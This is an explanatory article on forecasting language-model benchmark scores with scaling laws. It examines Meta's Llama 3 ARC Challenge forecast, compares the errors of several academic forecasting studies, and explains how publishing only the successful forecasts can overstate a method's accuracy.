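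The method does not work for multiple choice, because a model can soon succeed by guessing. It also leaves some jumps unexplained. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, pass rates rose faster with model size than the formula allows, so a curve fitted to small models would underestimate the pass rates of larger ones. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

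Hu and colleagues suggest that the acceleration occurs because a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows. This explanation fits the curves well, but they did not look inside the models to check it. The fact that some tasks need several reasoning steps would not explain the acceleration. They proved that if each step follows their formula, progress on the whole task slows relative to the formula, because the hardest step increasingly limits the model.

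### Fine-tuning small models

Snell and colleagues make the jump happen earlier. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. They found that it lets weaker models rise above chance, and that more examples move the starting point further toward weak models. They measure that point as a pretraining loss, *E*, and fit

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and *k*, *α* and *C* are constants. They then reduce *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The formula gives the loss at which a model should start to do better than chance without any fine-tuning.

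They tested this on OpenLLaMA, an openly published family of models. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which were at or close to chance on four benchmarks, and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find the true starting points. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the more advanced checkpoints to see how early the method would still have worked.

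| Benchmark | Compute at the true starting point, relative to the largest run needed for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The 0.1 tolerance is generous. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' law, for example, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes more than five times as much compute, a larger gap in compute than any in the table. Many of the predictions were much closer than 0.1, but on GSM8K a failed prediction came between two successful ones, and the figure of 3.9 is based on the earlier success. The method also forecasts only where improvement starts, not how high the score will go.

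Meta's three Llama 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult coding benchmark. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned all three and predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to make progress at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not test the prediction because no Llama 2 model that large was available.

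## How did Meta forecast Llama 3's benchmark scores?

Meta published a forecast of an actual benchmark score for Llama 3, which OpenAI had not done for GPT-4. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step forecast for the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs to train. Meta says the forecast was only slightly too low. But Meta shows the result for just one benchmark, ARC Challenge, where the model scored so close to 100% that a rough guess would also have come close.

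### The ladder

Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters at compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs, and used IsoFLOP curves to find the best model size for each budget. These budgets spanned a factor of about 1,700, and Meta extrapolated by a further factor of 3,800 to reach the target model's budget.

Meta set the peak learning rate by model size and the batch size by compute budget, but used a 2,000-step warmup in every run. Assuming the smallest budget had the smallest batch and the largest budget had the largest, warmup took up about 14% of the best run at the smallest budget and 4% at the largest. Porian and colleagues found that long warmups raise the losses of small models, although warmup took up a far larger share of training in Kaplan and colleagues' runs than in Meta's.

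Meta also used small runs to choose its training data. It trained several small models on a candidate mix, predicted how a large model would do on that mix, and repeated this for other mixes. It then trained a larger model on the mix it chose and checked that model's benchmark scores. About half of the final mix was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, and the rest was code and multilingual text.

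### From compute to accuracy

Meta first forecast a soft metric, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is the model's loss on the answer's text. It fitted a straight line to this metric against training compute, using only the ladder models. The line presumably uses the logarithm of compute, because a straight line in compute itself would fall below zero long before 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs.

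The second step converts the log-likelihood into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat near the guessing rate, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. A forecast of this kind can be written as:

1. *x* = *p* − *q* × log *C*
2. accuracy = *g* + (*h* − *g*) / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*x* − *m*)))

Here *C* is compute, *x* is the negative log-likelihood, and *p* and *q* are the fitted constants in the first line. The sigmoid runs from *g*, the guessing rate, to *h*, the highest possible accuracy. Its midpoint is *m*, and *k* sets its steepness. Meta published none of these values.

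The ladder models probably covered only the lower part of the sigmoid, which gives little information about where the curve levels off. The smallest Llama 2 model, from Meta's previous generation, used about eight times as much compute as the largest ladder run. It scored 53.7% on ARC Challenge, according to Meta's model card for Llama 3. Meta added the Llama 2 models to the second fit, and the two larger ones scored 67.6% and 85.3%.

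This helped with the upper part of the curve, but it mixed models with different training data and tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. Suppose a Llama 2 model and a Llama 3 model each give a 100-character answer a total negative log-likelihood of 50. The average per token is about 1.6 for the Llama 2 model and 2.0 for the Llama 3 model, although they predict the answer equally well. Meta normalized its log-likelihoods, which solves this problem if Meta divided by the number of characters.

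Different training data can change the probabilities of the wrong options, and normalization does not remove this effect. Meta assumed one curve would fit both generations.

### How far the forecast extrapolated

Meta says its two-step forecast "extrapolates over four orders of magnitude". This slightly overstates the first step, which extrapolates by a factor of 3,800, or about 3.6 orders of magnitude. That is still more than the minimum factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's coding forecast.

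The second step extrapolated much less.

| | Compute to log-likelihood | Log-likelihood to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the fit | Ladder only | Ladder and Llama 2 |
| Largest model's share of the target's compute | 1/3,800 | About 1/50 |
| Best ARC Challenge score in the fit | Not published | 85.3% |

The base version of the 405-billion-parameter model scored 96.1%. If guessing scores 25%, the Llama 2 models already covered about 85% of the range between guessing and that score. Meta had to extend the accuracy curve by only about 11 percentage points, mostly along its flat upper end.

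This also makes the result a weak test of the first step. On a sigmoid from 25% to 100%, the slope at 96.1% is about a fifth of the slope at the midpoint, so an error in the log-likelihood that would move a score near the midpoint by 5 points would move this one by about 1 point. Judging the first step, which is the longer extrapolation, would require the predicted and measured log-likelihoods, and Meta reported neither.

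### A score near the ceiling

The creators of ARC Challenge selected science questions that two simple programs had both answered wrongly. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), none of the algorithms they tested did significantly better than guessing. By 2024, GPT-4 had scored 96.3% on the benchmark, and Meta's fine-tuned 405-billion-parameter model had scored 96.9%.

Meta gives a 95% interval of ±1.1 points for the base model's 96.1%, which implies a test of about 1,200 questions, of which the model got fewer than 50 wrong. A guess that the model would match GPT-4 would have been within 0.2 points of its score, and the midpoint between the best Llama 2 score and 100% would have been 3.5 points too low. Meta's forecast may have been better than either guess, but "slightly underestimates" is too vague to tell.

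Some of the underestimate may come from changes Meta made during the large run. It added more mathematical, non-English and recent text, and reduced the share of data it had come to consider lower quality. At the end, it averaged several checkpoints into the final model. Meta made these changes to improve the model, so a forecast from a ladder without them would tend to be too low. A sigmoid that levelled off too early would have the same effect.

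ARC Challenge isn't always easy to forecast. Patel and colleagues extrapolated the accuracy of the open model OLMo-3-7B from earlier in the same training run. A sigmoid fitted to the number of training steps had a typical error of 7 percentage points, and a curve based on loss on ordinary web text had one of 13. Their best proxy metric reduced the error to 2 points.

Meta writes about forecasting benchmarks in general and does not explain why it chose to show this one. Other benchmarks would have tested the method harder. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the base model scored 53.8%, well short of the ceiling, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 41.4%. On Winogrande, a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, the largest Llama 2 model scored 81.8% and the new model 82.2%, with about 50 times the compute. A forecast for Winogrande would have shown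 whether the method could predict such a small gain.

The method is also limited to compute-optimal models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took about as much compute as the largest Llama 2 model, because Meta trained it on far more text than is compute-optimal. It scored 78.6% on ARC Challenge, almost 7 points lower than the Llama 2 model. A forecast based on compute alone would have predicted about the same score for both.

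### Did Meta make the forecast in advance?

Meta writes in the caption to its graph that the analysis makes it possible to predict performance on ARC Challenge before pretraining starts. This claim about the method doesn't establish that Meta calculated this forecast before the run, and Meta published no dated record of a prediction.

Meta probably had everything it needed for the forecast before it trained the target model. It used the ladder of small runs to choose the target's size, so those runs must have come first, and the Llama 2 models already existed. It is unclear when Meta settled on the details of the second step, such as the shape of the curve and which older models to include.

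Meta knew roughly how good the model would be months before the paper appeared in July 2024. In April, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the unfinished model already scored around 85% on MMLU. The final base model scored 85.2%. Without a dated prediction, readers cannot rule out that Meta adjusted its forecast to fit early results, though there is no evidence that it did.

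When Meta released the first Llama 3 models that April, it also wrote that scaling laws let it predict results on key tasks before training, and gave the HumanEval coding benchmark as an example (Meta, 2024). The July paper contains no HumanEval forecast. The base model scored 61.0% on that benchmark, with an interval of ±7.5 points, so even an exact match would have only roughly confirmed the method. The fine-tuned model scored 89.0%, so users could have learned little about the finished product's coding ability from a forecast for the base model. On ARC Challenge, by contrast, the two versions differed by less than a point.

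### Choosing the model's size

Meta also used the ladder to decide how large to make the model. It plotted the best number of training tokens at each budget and fitted a power law:

best number of tokens = *A* × *C*^*α*

Extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, the scaling law gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

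Readers can't reproduce the recommended number of tokens from the constants in the paper. Meta gives *α* as 0.53 and *A* as 0.29, which yields only 10.5 trillion tokens. Czech and colleagues refitted the data from Meta's graph and got 0.537 for *α*. With that value the result is 15.8 trillion, so rounding probably explains most of the difference.

An exponent above one half means the optimal number of training tokens grows faster than the optimal number of parameters as compute increases. From the largest small-run compute budget to the target budget, tokens grow by a factor of about 84 under Meta's law and parameters by about 45. The recommended ratio therefore rises to about 41 tokens per parameter, about twice the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

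The close match between 402 and 405 billion shows that Meta followed its forecast, but not that the forecast was right. To test that, Meta would have had to train models of other sizes with the same enormous amount of compute.

Meta was not very worried about the exact model size because its IsoFLOP curves became flatter near the bottom as compute grew. The curves also flatten under Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the Chinchilla law, where halving or doubling the best model size raises the loss by about 0.02 at 10^20 FLOPs but only about 0.002 at Llama 3's budget. The increase gets smaller because a given error in size adds a fixed percentage to the part of the loss that training can still remove, and that part shrinks as compute grows.

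The wasted share of compute stays at about a sixth, though. The flat curve makes a sizing mistake hard to notice in the model's performance, but that share costs far more at this scale.

The refit by Czech and colleagues suggests that the curve is fairly flat near its minimum. If their direct fit is right, the best model for the budget would have had roughly 640 billion parameters and been trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, but Meta's procedure would have wasted only 6.5% of the compute.

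### An improvement that vanished at scale

Meta reports one case where an experiment on a small model would have given a misleading forecast for the large one. The experiment tested a change to annealing, the final part of training, when Meta lowers the learning rate to zero and increases the share of high-quality text in the data. Meta added the training questions from MATH and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, to this phase, then tested the models on separate questions from the same benchmarks.

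The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the 405-billion-parameter model's improvement was negligible. Meta did not say whether the percentages are relative gains or percentage points, and it gave no figures for the larger model.

A ceiling effect might explain part of the result on GSM8K, where the final base model scored 89.0%, but not the result on MATH, where it got almost half the questions wrong. Meta suggests that the larger model was already good enough at reasoning and at learning from examples in the prompt that it didn't need practice on these problems. This is plausible, but results from two model sizes can't show at what size the benefit faded or why. Meta left the benchmark training questions out of the annealing data for its released models.

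Meta nevertheless used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge other specialized data sets. It took a half-trained model and annealed it on 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the new data set and the rest from the usual mix. This takes less compute than training a ladder of models for every data set, but a test at one size cannot show whether a benefit shrinks as models get larger. If Meta had judged the GSM8K questions only this way, it would have expected a large gain in the 405-billion-parameter model too.

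## How accurate are benchmark forecasts when outsiders can check them?

Several research groups have published benchmark forecasts along with the models, scores or code that others need to check them. Most extrapolated by factors of about 5 to 200, and their accuracy forecasts were off by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points. The errors varied widely between tasks. In one study, the forecast for MMLU was within 1 point of the actual score, while the forecast for ARC Challenge, the benchmark Meta chose to show for Llama 3, was 10 points too low.

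Nearly all of these forecasts were made after the target runs had finished. The researchers set aside the results of the largest models, fitted curves to the rest and compared the predictions with the known scores. No study that stays within one model family describes a forecast fixed before the target run ended, so the researchers could have chosen between methods after seeing the results.

### An average over 17 tasks

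Gadre and colleagues, who forecast the loss of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.7%, also forecast how often it would answer benchmark questions wrongly. They extrapolated its loss on C4 web text and converted that loss into an error rate with a second curve:

error rate = *ε* − *k* × *e*^(−*γ* × loss)

The constants *ε*, *k* and *γ* come from a fit to the small models. When the loss is high, the last term is close to zero and the error rate is near *ε*. As the loss falls, the last term grows and the error rate drops.

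The five tiny runs behind the loss forecast were not enough for this second curve, so the researchers added a model with 1.4 billion parameters. This raised the ladder's total compute to about a twentieth of the target's and lowered the extrapolation ratio from about 280 to 24. For a target trained on RedPajama, an open mix of web pages, code and books, the forecast of the average error rate over 17 tasks had a relative error of 0.05%, compared with 10.6% without the added model.

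The 0.05% relative error was partly luck. If the model got 40% of the questions wrong, the forecast missed by 0.02 percentage points, and a different sample of questions would probably have changed the score by more than that. The same method missed by 0.14% and 2.9% for models trained on two other text datasets, and by 3.6% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. At a 40% error rate, the largest of these misses would be about 1.4 percentage points, which is still a good forecast.

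Forecasts for single tasks were far worse. The table gives the misses for the 6.9-billion-parameter model as percentages of its error rate.

| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | 17-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

In HellaSwag, a model picks which of several endings best continues a short description. If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong, a forecast of its error rate that is off by 80% misses by 24 percentage points.

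Gadre and colleagues don't explain why the forecasts were so much worse for single tasks. One likely reason is that tasks start to improve at different losses, so their average changes more gradually than any one of them and is easier to fit with a simple curve. Random errors also partly cancel in an average. If 17 tasks had independent errors of 20% each, their average would typically be off by about 5%.

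The 17 tasks come from a larger set of 46. Gadre and colleagues kept a task if at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance on it. This rule doesn't depend on the target model's performance, so a developer could apply it in advance. But it also means the accurate forecast leaves out harder tests such as MMLU, on which their models scored close to chance.

### Forecasting one task at a time

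Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast each task separately. Their main targets were two openly published OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. They extrapolated from a "ladder" of 16 small runs, which combined four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four training lengths, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Together, these runs used 3.2% as much compute as the smaller target and 1.3% as much as the larger one. The targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder.

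Like Meta, they forecast in two steps. They first fitted the Chinchilla form to the loss on the text of the correct answer, measured per byte to reduce the effect of the tokenizer. They then fitted a sigmoid from that loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 checkpoints saved during the small runs. They added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy because, on some tasks, the small models gave too little information about the top of the curve.

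| Benchmark | Error for 7B model (points) | Error for 13B model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

Bhagia and colleagues report that they predicted the first four tasks to within 2 points for both models, which is very nearly true. HellaSwag, the least accurately predicted task in the earlier study, is among the most accurately predicted here. This study used a larger ladder with many more data points than the earlier one, and took its soft metric from the task itself instead of general web text.

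On ARC Challenge, the errors from the two steps compounded. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the first step predicted a loss 7% too high. Even with the correct loss, the second step would have predicted an accuracy 7.6% too low. Together, the two steps underestimated accuracy by 16.9%, or 10.4 percentage points.

Bhagia and colleagues suggest that noise causes the forecast errors. Across ten tasks, they found a correlation of 0.82 between the error of the second step and how much the task's loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of their largest small model. But the correlation, calculated from their published figures, falls to about 0.33 without Winogrande, which was the noisiest task and the worst predicted. They left Winogrande and BoolQ out of their main results. CommonsenseQA's loss also fluctuated more than ARC Challenge's, yet its forecast was three times as accurate.

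The fitted constants suggest another possible cause. The exponent for model size is 0.23 in the law for MMLU, so the benefit of a larger model fades slowly. For ARC Challenge it is 0.79, so the law predicts almost no gain from going beyond 1.3 billion parameters. The real 7-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than this law allows for a model of any size trained on as much text. The exponents for ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA are similarly high, but the loss forecast for OpenBookQA was fine. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so some of the 5-point miss in its score forecast may be chance.

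The errors depended heavily on the choice of soft metric. Bhagia and colleagues also tried the loss on C4 and a loss that takes the wrong options into account. With the loss on C4, the error on ARC Challenge fell from 10.4 points to 0.9 for the smaller target, but the error on HellaSwag rose from 1.2 to 3.7. Averaged over the eight tasks, the loss on C4 did better than the metric they recommend. They prefer theirs because it did best on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have the most questions, and because general web text may be a poor guide to tasks in other fields. Anyone who picked the best of the three metrics for each task after seeing the results could report that all eight forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model were within 2 points.

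Benchmark format also limits these results. In every test above, the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer, and the model never sees the options side by side. In the other common format, the model sees all the options and answers with a letter. This better reflects what large models can do, but small models score at chance on it. To forecast MMLU in this format, Bhagia and colleagues had to use checkpoints from the target runs, up to about halfway through the smaller run and a quarter of the way through the larger. The forecasts were then within 0.4 points, but by that point the developer has already spent much of the budget.

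They later applied the same ladder to a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, an extrapolation ratio of almost 600. Errors were larger overall, but those on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa stayed within 3 points. When they shrank the ladder to a thousandth of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute, the error on MMLU rose from 1.3% of the score to about 12%.

### Is the second step necessary?

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that developers should skip the soft metric and extrapolate accuracy directly. Their formula is

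−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^*α*

where *C* is compute, *A* and *α* are constants fitted for each benchmark, and *Q* is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. It resembles OpenAI's coding formula for GPT-4, but OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates on separate problems. Here the researchers take the logarithm of the average score, so the formula predicts the figure that people quote.

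Suppose a model scores 62.5% on a test with four options per question. Guessing scores 25%, so *Q* is 0.5 and −ln *Q* is 0.693. If *α* is 0.25, −ln *Q* for a run with 6.7 times the compute is 0.693 × 6.7^(−0.25), or 0.431. This gives a *Q* of 0.65 and an accuracy of about 74%.

Researchers at Apple trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. In their main test, they kept 20 tokens per parameter, fitted a formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and predicted the benchmark scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The error was 0.7 points on ARC Challenge, 3.0 on HellaSwag and 5.6, the largest, on the math problems of GSM8K. A version of the formula for models with different numbers of tokens per parameter had an error of 1.8 points on held-out runs.

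Krajewski and colleagues then tried two-step forecasts on the same models. These missed by 4.4 points with a straight line as the second step and 4.7 with a sigmoid, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. (The paper's two comparisons give slightly different averages for the direct formula.) The researchers conclude that errors compound when the output of one fitted curve is the input to another. This also happened in the ARC Challenge forecast for OLMo 2.

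Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. When they predicted accuracy from model size and data in one step, their average errors exceeded 30 points. But their one-step formula had seven constants, and they fitted it to only 16 final results. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted curve did not depend on model size. Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to far more runs, so overfitting explains the difference between the two results better than the number of steps does.

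The extrapolation distances also differ. Krajewski and colleagues drop every run that scores less than 5 points above chance and extrapolate by less than a factor of 7. Under those conditions accuracy is already rising along a clear curve, so ignoring the soft metric does little harm to the forecast. The test also excludes the weaker models that a two-step forecast can use in its first step, so it can't show any benefit from including them. Nobody has compared the two methods with equally simple formulas at an extrapolation ratio of 100 or more.

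The direct method also depends on the training data. Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4 alone. The formula fit well on eight benchmarks, but scores on code and math stayed close to chance, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

### Solutions that the model writes out

Most of these benchmarks are multiple choice. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* instead tests forecasts on math problems that require a written solution. The researchers used checkpoints from eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. They fitted a curve to the checkpoints that took the least compute, used it to predict the largest model's performance at the end of training, and repeated this as they added checkpoints that took more compute.

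On GSM8K, forecasts based on compute became reliable once the fit included checkpoints with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error then settled at around 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a model with a true pass rate of 3%, that means a forecast between 2.1% and 4.3%.

The paper also tested forecasts based on model size and tokens, and forecasts based on the probability the model gives to a reference solution. The probability-based forecasts had more stable constants but were only about as accurate as the other two kinds. To use them, a developer would also need to forecast the probabilities the target model will give to the reference solutions.

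With one attempt per problem, the law based on compute levels off at a pass rate of about 14% on GSM8K, while the law based on size and tokens levels off at about 2%. Both describe the same Pythia models reasonably well within the range of the data, but these limits are a reason not to extend such curves much further.

### Predicting the rest of a run from its beginning

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by forecasting from the early steps of the target run itself, because model size and recipe then stay the same and only the amount of training grows. Patel and colleagues forecast OLMo-3-7B's accuracy at 1.4 million steps from its first 80,000. Across ten benchmarks, forecasts from their proxy metrics were off by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

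However, the proxy metrics were the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA their forecasts were off by 6.9 points, while the compute curve was almost exactly right. On ARC-Easy they were off by 4.9 points, while the loss curve was off by 0.1. With only one run and one final score per benchmark, some of the near-perfect forecasts are bound to be luck.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to continue accuracy curves instead of choosing a formula. They trained it on 144 openly published runs, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each scored on 66 tasks. NeuNeu predicts the rest of a new run's accuracy curve from its accuracy over the first fifth of training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of text.

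NeuNeu's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for sigmoids that convert loss into accuracy. Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoids the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have, but not the new run's own early scores, which seem to matter most. A version of NeuNeu that used only past accuracy, not loss, had an error of 2.1 points on MMLU, compared with 2.0 for the full version, and 1.6 on ARC Challenge, compared with 1.4.

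NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. Most of the other studies give a single number per task, so a developer can't tell which forecasts are reliable.

These tests cover at most a fivefold increase in compute within each run, but they include models unlike the ones NeuNeu learned from, such as Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with a different architecture. The sigmoids' errors on these models were about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models.

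### Using other developers' models as the ladder

Outsiders who can't train a ladder of small models can use models that other developers have published. Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, fitted sigmoids to scores against the logarithm of training compute across many model families. When he extrapolated to ten times more compute, his forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks, were off by about 6 percentage points. For individual BIG-Bench tasks, the average error was about 18 points. Gadre and colleagues also found that averages are easier to predict than single tasks, but Owen's errors are larger because his models differ in data and training methods as well as compute.

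In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to separate differences between model families from the effect of scale. They reduced the benchmark scores of around 100 public models to a few underlying measures of ability. They assumed that these measures rise steadily with the logarithm of compute in every family, but that some families get more ability from the same compute. They then used a sigmoid to convert ability into the score on a new task. With this method, they predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from its scores on simpler tests.

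They also checked their fitted curves on models that came out later, which none of the single-family studies above did. On its own, though, the method can predict only how a model with known scores will do on another test. To predict how an untrained model will do, a developer must also know how efficiently the model's family turns compute into ability, which requires smaller models from the same family.

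Models can also become more efficient over time. *Prescriptive Scaling* (2026) estimates the upper edge of the scores that models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, and compares earlier models with later ones. That edge stayed about the same for most tasks but kept rising for mathematics, so a forecast of math scores based on older models would have been too low.

### Do most tasks scale predictably?

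The most direct challenge to all of this work is *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. It goes back to the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had scored and asks how accuracy on each one changes as loss falls. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, follow the smooth curve that such forecasts assume. The paper sorts the other 28 into five groups:

- **Inverse:** scores get worse as loss falls.
- **Nonmonotonic:** scores change direction along the way.
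- **Noisy:** scores improve but jump around too much for a close fit.
- **Trendless:** scores show no clear relationship with loss.
- **Breakthrough:** scores stay flat and then rise quickly.

The 39% figure describes the shape of curves on finished models. The paper made no forecasts and measured no forecast errors, so it doesn't show that the other 61% of tasks would have been predicted badly. Some of the irregular tasks may be more predictable than that label suggests. The breakthrough tasks fit a sigmoid better than the curve the paper assumed. Meta and Bhagia and colleagues both used sigmoids, which a forecaster can extrapolate once scores have begun to rise.

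The models were also small by current standards, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and a task can look trendless simply because none of the models can do it yet. Gadre and colleagues had kept 17 of the same 46 tasks (37%) for much the same reason. The two selection rules differ, but both suggest that well under half of the tasks gave a usable signal in these models.

The paper's other finding, which is harder to rebut, is that a trend can reverse when researchers change the text they use to measure loss. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on RedPajama did better than models trained on C4 at the same loss on C4 text. When the researchers instead measured loss on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 did better. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve with one test text and clearly different curves with the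 other.

A plausible explanation is that RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 contains little, so a model trained on C4 needs to be much more capable in general to reach the same loss on code as one trained on RedPajama. The reversal is therefore a serious problem for a developer who uses loss to compare data sets, but it matters less for one who trains the ladder and the target on the same mix.

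Changes to the test itself can have a similar effect. The paper compares ten tasks that two research groups had both used to test models trained on C4 and other shared data sets. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. BoolQ showed a visible trend in only one group's results because the other group's models covered too narrow a range of losses. The software behind one set of results also had the wrong answer key for Social IQa. Some apparently unpredictable scaling therefore comes from faults in measurement, which researchers can fix.

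Krajewski and colleagues present their results as a reply to claims that benchmark scaling is unreliable. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Krajewski and colleagues accept that a task becomes predictable only above some level of compute, which differs between tasks, and that the curve holds only for one mix of training data. They also tested 12 popular benchmarks, at least five of which had already passed the selection rule of Gadre and colleagues. Success on those benchmarks is weak evidence about whether tasks that failed the rule are predictable.

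Better training may also explain part of the difference. Krajewski and colleagues used a consistent rule to carry the learning rate from small models to large ones. In their later paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues found that small models are much easier to tune badly than larger ones. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9% came close to the best achievable loss for a 4-million-parameter model, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. Badly tuned small runs could make a regular benchmark trend look irregular.

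That later paper also presents a more hopeful view of loss itself. It relies on evidence that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. A developer could then use loss to choose the better of two designs without knowing what either will score. But Lourie and colleagues still say that many abilities are impossible to predict in advance, so this use of loss doesn't make the benchmark forecasts reliable.

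An experiment could settle much of the dispute. Krajewski and colleagues have released the losses and scores of their models. Researchers could fix the formula and the test software in advance, run all 46 disputed tasks on a comparable set of models with up to 17 billion parameters, and report the error for every task. If most of the irregular tasks became predictable, the earlier failures would come from models that were too small or poorly tuned. If they stayed irregular, the direct formula's success would owe a lot to the choice of benchmarks. The test should also extrapolate much further than a factor of 7, because developers planning large runs usually have to.

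### Comparing the errors

The table lists errors in percentage points of accuracy unless otherwise noted. Ranges in brackets show the best and worst single task. The studies used different tasks, and a small error at a small extrapolation ratio is not necessarily better than a larger error at a large ratio.

| Study | Fitted on | Target | Extrapolation ratio | Tasks | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
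| Gadre and colleagues | 6 runs, up to 1.4B parameters | 6.9B model, three data sets | 24 | Average of 17 | 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate |
| Gadre and colleagues | Same | Same | 24 | 4 single tasks | 2% to 82% of the error rate |
| Bhagia and colleagues | 16 runs, up to 1.3B parameters | OLMo 2 7B | 80 | 8 | 3.8 (0.6 to 10.4) |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Same | OLMo 2 13B | 200 | 8 | 4.2 (0.3 to 11.1) |
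| Krajewski and colleagues | Runs up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs | Models up to 17B | Up to 6.7 | 12 | 2.0 (0.5 to 5.6) |
| *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations* | Pythia checkpoints | Pythia 12B | Up to about 100 | GSM8K | About 10% of the log pass rate |
| Patel and colleagues | First 80,000 steps of the run | OLMo-3-7B at 1.4 million steps | 18 | 10 | 2.4 (0.1 to 6.9) |
| Hu and colleagues (NeuNeu) | Other runs, and the first fifth of the target run | Rest of the run | Up to 5 | 66 | 2.0 |
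| Owen | Smaller published models | Larger published models | 10 | BIG-Bench Hard average | 6 |
| Owen | Same | Same | 10 | Single BIG-Bench tasks | 18 |

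## What have developers left out of their published forecasts?

Most of the academic studies above list the error for every task they tried, whether it was half a point or 10 points. Companies that train large models usually publish only one or two graphs. Seven companies have described forecasts or ladders for large language models in enough detail to compare. Only one of them gave a numerical error, and none published a dated record of a forecast made before the result was known.

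These omissions matter because a close match may come from an accurate method or from post-selection, where the developer makes many forecasts and publishes the ones that came out well. Developers can select among benchmarks, training runs and ways of fitting the curve.

### Selecting benchmarks

Suppose a developer forecasts its new model's scores on 40 benchmarks, and the errors are independent, average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Ignoring direction, the average miss is 8 × √(2/π), or about 6.4 points, which is poor. But each forecast has about a 2.5% chance of landing within a quarter of a point of the true score, so the developer can expect about one of the 40 to be nearly perfect, which it can put on a graph, and about eight to be within 2 points.

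| Forecasts made | Average miss of the best one (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 0.25 |

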